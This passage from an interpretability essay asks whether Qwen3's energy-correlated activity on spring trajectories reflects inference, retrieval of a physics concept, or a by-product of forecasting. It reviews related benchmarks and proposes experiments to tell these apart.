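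Song and colleagues favour the view that the model inferred energy from the numbers. In the first version of their paper, they write that the model recovers the concept of energy from raw time series and forecasts physical systems "despite having no explicit prior exposure". Qwen3 was probably not trained on these particular trajectories, but its training text includes physics and certainly covers springs and energy.

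### Longer histories and larger models

The correlations grow as the history gets longer, which fits all three hypotheses. If the model infers energy, more steps average out rounding errors and determine the frequencies more precisely. The longer history would also make a by-product such as the phase more precise. If the model retrieves a concept, more cycles make the motion easier to recognise.

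Recognition might produce a sudden jump in each run, but pooling many runs would make the growth look gradual. Suppose the concept becomes active at a different history length in each run. Once it is active, a coordinate equals the kinetic energy. Before that, the coordinate is unrelated noise with the same average and spread. The pooled correlation then equals the share of runs in which the concept is active, so it rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75 as the concept becomes active in more runs.

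Calculating the correlation separately for each run would reveal such jumps. Sudden recognition would produce correlations near 1 in some runs and scattered around zero in the rest, whereas gradual sharpening would improve all the runs together. A sudden change would still not prove retrieval, because a model could also switch abruptly between two numerical methods.

The correlations also increase with model size. Larger models usually remember more physics, learn more from their context and forecast more accurately, so this trend doesn't favour any of the hypotheses either. A more informative comparison would match the models on forecast error, for instance by giving the smaller model a longer history. If the larger model still had stronger correlations, forecast accuracy alone would not explain the difference.

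Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 were presumably trained on plenty of physics text too, but their correlations vary across layers differently from Qwen3's, so such training is not enough to produce Qwen3's profile. Retrieval is still possible, because the families could store the concept in different layers or differ in how readily they recognise the motion.

### Stored sequences and stored concepts

Liu and colleagues considered whether LLaMA-2 could have memorised the series they tested. There are 10^3000 possible series of a thousand three-digit values, but the training text contained only about 10^12 tokens. They concluded that memorisation was highly unlikely, but recommended further tests for leaked data.

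For springs, 10^3000 is far too high a count, because nearly all of those series are noise. The position of a mass in the three-mass chain depends on eight numbers: two for the drift, and an amplitude, a frequency and a phase for each of the two vibration patterns. Shifting and rescaling the series removes two of them. If each of the remaining six can take a thousand distinguishable values, there are 10^18 series. That is still a million times the number of tokens in the training text, so the model can't have stored them one by one.

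The argument is much weaker for a single oscillator, because only the frequency and phase remain after rescaling. At the same resolution, these give only a million series, and a large collection of text could in principle contain a close match for each.

Even where the argument works, it rules out only that the model memorized the sequences. A concept takes little space to store and applies to any number of series. The formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is a few tokens long and appears constantly in physics texts. The number of possible trajectories therefore has no bearing on whether the model learned about energy from text. Liu and colleagues leave open how much training on language helps a transformer learn dynamical systems in context.

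### The case for each explanation

Text-trained models can learn the rules behind a series of numbers, which inferring energy would require. LLaMA-2 learned the transition probabilities of Markov chains that Liu and colleagues had drawn at random, so it could not have learned them from text. Energy can also be derived from coordinates without physics texts. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a discovery system that starts with only space and time coordinates, first explores simple concepts such as mass and later reaches energy. The system still found the important laws when some of its experiments were randomly removed.

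But AI-Newton is designed to find concepts and laws, while a language model is trained only to predict the next token. A linear rule on past positions can forecast a spring's motion without calculating energy, so anyone who claims the model inferred energy from the numbers has to explain why it would calculate energy at all. One possible reason is to reduce the effect of rounding.

A model could retrieve energy from what it learned in physics texts even if energy didn't help it predict the trajectory. These texts mention springs, oscillations and energy together so often that one idea could activate the others. Retrieval could also explain why the correlations were strongest for T − V, the textbook choice of Lagrangian.

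An association retrieved from physics text would identify energy as the topic but not give its amount. A feature that represented only this topic would stay roughly constant throughout a run instead of rising and falling with the kinetic energy. For retrieval to explain the correlations, the model must also have learned to apply the concept of energy to digits, perhaps from worked examples and tables of measurements.

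The by-product hypothesis assumes the least. Any model that forecasts the motion has to represent something about it, and many simple descriptions of an oscillation correlate with energy. The hypothesis would fail if the signal tracked energy across springs of different stiffness.

### The same digits under different labels

The most direct test for retrieval keeps the digits and changes the words before them:

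1. Simulate several hundred chains and convert each to digits once, so that every label comes with identical numbers.
2. Write four introductions: one about masses on springs, one about the prices of three related stocks, one that only explains the format, and one of neutral filler text. Use at least five wordings of each, all equally long and without numerals. Also run the digits with no introduction.
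3. Insert the true position of the third mass after every step, and record the activity at the vertical bar before it.
4. Fit a readout for each energy on half of the runs, using only the format introduction. Test it on the other half under every label.
5. Compare each run with itself across labels, in both the strength of the signal and the forecast error.

Fitting the readout only once prevents each label from getting its own best-matching coordinates. The forecast error matters because a finance label could make the model forecast less accurately, which would also weaken an energy signal that is a by-product of forecasting. Retrieval would be the better explanation if the signal weakened while the forecasts stayed equally accurate.

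The test should include short histories, because a physics label adds a fixed amount of information, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the history grows. If the label gave the model as much information as 20 steps of history, it would supply 38% of the total at 32 steps (20 out of 52), but only 4% at 512 steps. An experiment with only long histories could therefore miss the label's effect.

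Several wordings are necessary because language models react to details irrelevant to the physics. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. The model correctly answered 36 joules each time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

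They built 155 such problems, each in four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to verify that the detail can't affect the answer. In half of the 140 problems in the main analysis, the irrelevant detail lowered Qwen's probability for the correct answer by at least 39%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did so in 23% of the problems. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the correct answer, such as a torque of 6.9 next to an answer of 6.928. A label for the spring experiment should therefore contain no numbers, and a difference between labels should count only if it is larger than the differences between wordings of the same label.

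Mishra and colleagues also traced part of this effect to four attention heads in one layer of Qwen. Switching off these heads in 20 strongly affected problems removed the drop in probability and, on average, reversed it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. If a physics label strengthened the energy signal, the same method could identify the heads that carry information from the label to the vertical bar.

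In a related experiment, *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) gave three models 97 physics problems. The models chose input values, saw the resulting outputs and had to find the equation relating them. The table shows how often they succeeded as the researchers removed more of the problem text.

| Text provided | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the problem | 66% | 63% | 23% |
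| Descriptions and names of the variables | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Names of the variables only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Neutral names such as var_1 | 31% | 28% | 12% |

Without meaningful text, all three models solved about half as many problems. The two stronger models also ran more experiments on the problems they solved, averaging 20 instead of 7 to 11. Chen and colleagues see this as a shift from recognising a problem to exploring it. But the full description gives a model more than the topic, and a model can sometimes derive the equation from it without running experiments. The results show that words help a model write down an equation, but forecasting digits may depend on them less.

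### Benchmarks that alter the laws

Another way to limit recall is to change the equation. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 239 problems of two types in *LLM-SRBench*. For 111 problems, they rearranged a known physics equation to solve for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. The physics problems in this second group are damped oscillators, which are closely related to the spring systems.

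The best methods found 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the partly invented ones, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini. Some recall was still possible. GPT-4o-mini got 7% of the rearranged equations right from the description alone, even though Shojaee and colleagues had already discarded those that a language model could guess without data. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns that rearranged equations can keep recognisable parts and that the descriptions provide hints.

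*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) changed the laws themselves, for example by altering an exponent or replacing addition with multiplication. It made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones and placed each in three settings of increasing complexity. When a law stood alone, GPT-5 identified 90% of the slightly altered laws and 88% of the heavily altered ones. In the most complex setting, it identified 73% and 40%. These results are good evidence that a strong model can infer an unfamiliar law from numbers, at least when it can choose its own experiments and reason at length.

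Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, separated the familiar part of a law from the new part. They first tested which published formulas from 118 research problems each of 14 models could write down when given only a list of the variables. They then added new terms to the formulas and let the models query a simulator of each altered law.

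The models recovered at least the original part of the altered law in 92% of attempts when all 14 of them knew the original formula, and in 61% when none did. They found the complete altered law in only 12–13% of attempts in either case. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, every model found the published formula but none found the added term.

Recall seems to have helped models find the familiar part of the law but not the new terms. The comparison is imperfect because the formulas that every model knows may also be simpler, and so easier to find from data. Models varied greatly in their ability to find new terms. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of all problems, and in 39% of those whose original formula no model knew.

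These benchmarks score the equations that models write. They show that language models can both recall equations and infer them from numbers, but they don't show which process produces the energy-correlated activity in Qwen3. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model on an altered physical law and measuring its internal activity.

*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) reports that a linear readout of the activity in InternVL3-1B, a small model that processes images and text, was over 90% accurate at distinguishing scenes with ordinary physics from scenes with altered laws. After fine-tuning, the model's activity contained more information about the demonstrations in the prompt when the laws were altered, and more about the test scene when they were ordinary. That could mean that the model relies on stored knowledge when it fits and on the context when it doesn't. The 90% figure is weaker evidence,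 because a readout could use any visible difference between the scenes.

### A spring that breaks the textbook formula

For springs, a useful altered law would make the textbook energy change during a run while another quantity stays constant. One way to do this is to take the oscillator with m = 1 and k = 4 and add a force of 0.5v² that always points to the right, whichever way the mass is moving:

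a = −4x + 0.5v²

The textbook energy E = ½v² + 2x² now changes at the rate 0.5v³, so it rises when the mass moves right and falls when it moves left. The motion still repeats, however, and the following quantity stays constant:

I = 4 − (4 + 4x − ½v²) · e^(−x)

The table follows a mass released at x = −0.5 as it moves to the right.

| Position x | Speed | Textbook energy E | Conserved quantity I |
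|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.70 |

If the model applies the textbook formula, its signal for total energy should more than double and return to its starting value in every cycle. If it works out the conserved quantity from the numbers, the signal should stay flat within each run and differ between runs. If the signal is a by-product, it should keep following whatever it followed before, such as the squared displacement. The signal might also disappear, which would fit retrieval if the unusual motion no longer activates the concept. This outcome is less likely here because the mass still swings smoothly back and forth, only further to one side.

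The textbook energy E has a correlation of about 0.99 with the position x during a run, so activity that only tracks position would look like a retrieved formula. Reversing the added force in half of the runs solves this, because E then falls as x rises in those runs. The correlation between x and E cancels in the pooled data, while a real signal for E would track E in both halves.

The width of the swing is also constant within a run, so it could be mistaken for the conserved quantity, I. The stiffness and the strength of the added force should therefore vary between runs, so that swings of equal width have different values of I. All runs need the same scale for converting positions to digits.

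The experiment should include ordinary springs as a control. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) similarly uses one simulated room that obeys normal physics and 14 others that each change one law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) could supply further laws, since it simulates particles moving under various non-standard forces.

A signal that followed I would rule out the textbook formula as its source, but not all knowledge of physics. The same motion occurs without the added force if the mass depends on position, as e^(−x), and the spring is suitable. I is the energy of that system, so a model with a general concept of energy, and not just the formula for a spring, could also arrive at I.

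### A kinetic-energy feature learned from text

If the model retrieves a concept of energy learned from physics text, the same internal activity should appear when it processes text about energy and when it processes the digits of a trajectory. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on ordinary text can be used to test this. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, lists a feature for "terms related to kinetic energy and its management" in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. The feature comes from Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for that model.

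The feature's label needs checking first because GPT-4o-mini wrote it automatically and Neuronpedia shows no example texts that activate the feature. The words the feature promotes most are all forms of "energy", so it may represent energy in general. It is active on only about one token in 1,600, far less often than a feature tracking the energy of a vibrating chain would have to be.

An experimenter could test it as follows:

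1. Give Llama-3.1-8B sentences about kinetic energy, other kinds of energy and unrelated topics, to find out what activates the feature.
2. Convert spring trajectories to numbers below 1,000, each of which is a single token for this model.
3. Check how well the SAE reconstructs the activity on these numbers. It learned from web text, so it may do badly on long lists of digits.
4. Measure the feature on the trajectories, on the same numbers in shuffled order and on stock prices.
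5. Where it is active, correlate it with the kinetic energy, and repeat the calculation with energies swapped between runs.

Because the experimenter chooses the feature in advance, a strong correlation is much less likely to arise by chance than in a search through thousands of features. With 20 independent values, a single unrelated feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.2.

A feature that is active on every trajectory but doesn't vary with the kinetic energy would show that the model recognises the topic. If its activation instead rose and fell with the kinetic energy, that would strongly support retrieval. An inactive feature would be harder to interpret, because the SAE may have split the concept among several features, or the model may use a different direction for numbers than for words.

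An experimenter can also run the test in the opposite direction, which avoids relying on one feature, by fitting a readout for kinetic energy on the digits and applying it to ordinary text. If passages about moving objects gave higher values than passages about prices or music, and fast objects gave higher values than slow ones, the model would be using a shared representation. The passages should contain no numbers, because the readout might otherwise respond to their size.

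### Leaving physics out of the training text

The table's last prediction requires a model that has read widely but not about physics. It wouldn't have to be large, because the peak in the middle layers was already present in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. An experimenter could train three models of about that size:

- one on a normal collection of text,
- one on the same collection with the physics documents replaced by other technical writing that contains as many numbers,
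- one with an equal amount of randomly chosen text replaced.

The third model would show how much the results vary when the training text changes but still includes physics. Matching the quantity of numbers matters because physics documents contain many tables, and a model trained on fewer numbers may forecast less well for that reason alone.

Removing all physics from the training text would be difficult, since energy also comes up in chemistry, engineering and sport. Before looking at trajectories, the experimenter should check whether the filtered model can still complete the formula for kinetic energy or identify which of two moving objects has more of it. If it can't, but its forecasts are as accurate as the normal model's and its activity correlates with energy as strongly, retrieval is not needed to explain either result.

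Adding a concept would take fewer resources than removing one. The experimenter could invent a quantity for the three-mass chain, such as the distance between the outer masses multiplied by the squared speed of the middle one, and give it a made-up name. They would then train Qwen3 further on textbook-style passages that define the quantity and give worked examples but contain no trajectories. A second invented quantity, left out of the passages, would serve as a control.

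If activity on the digits followed the taught quantity more closely after the extra training, and tracking of the control quantity did not improve, that would show that a concept learned from text can become a signal that tracks numbers. Retrieval of energy would then be more plausible. If nothing changed, retrieval would look less likely, though brief extra training is a weak substitute for the many mentions of energy in the original training text.
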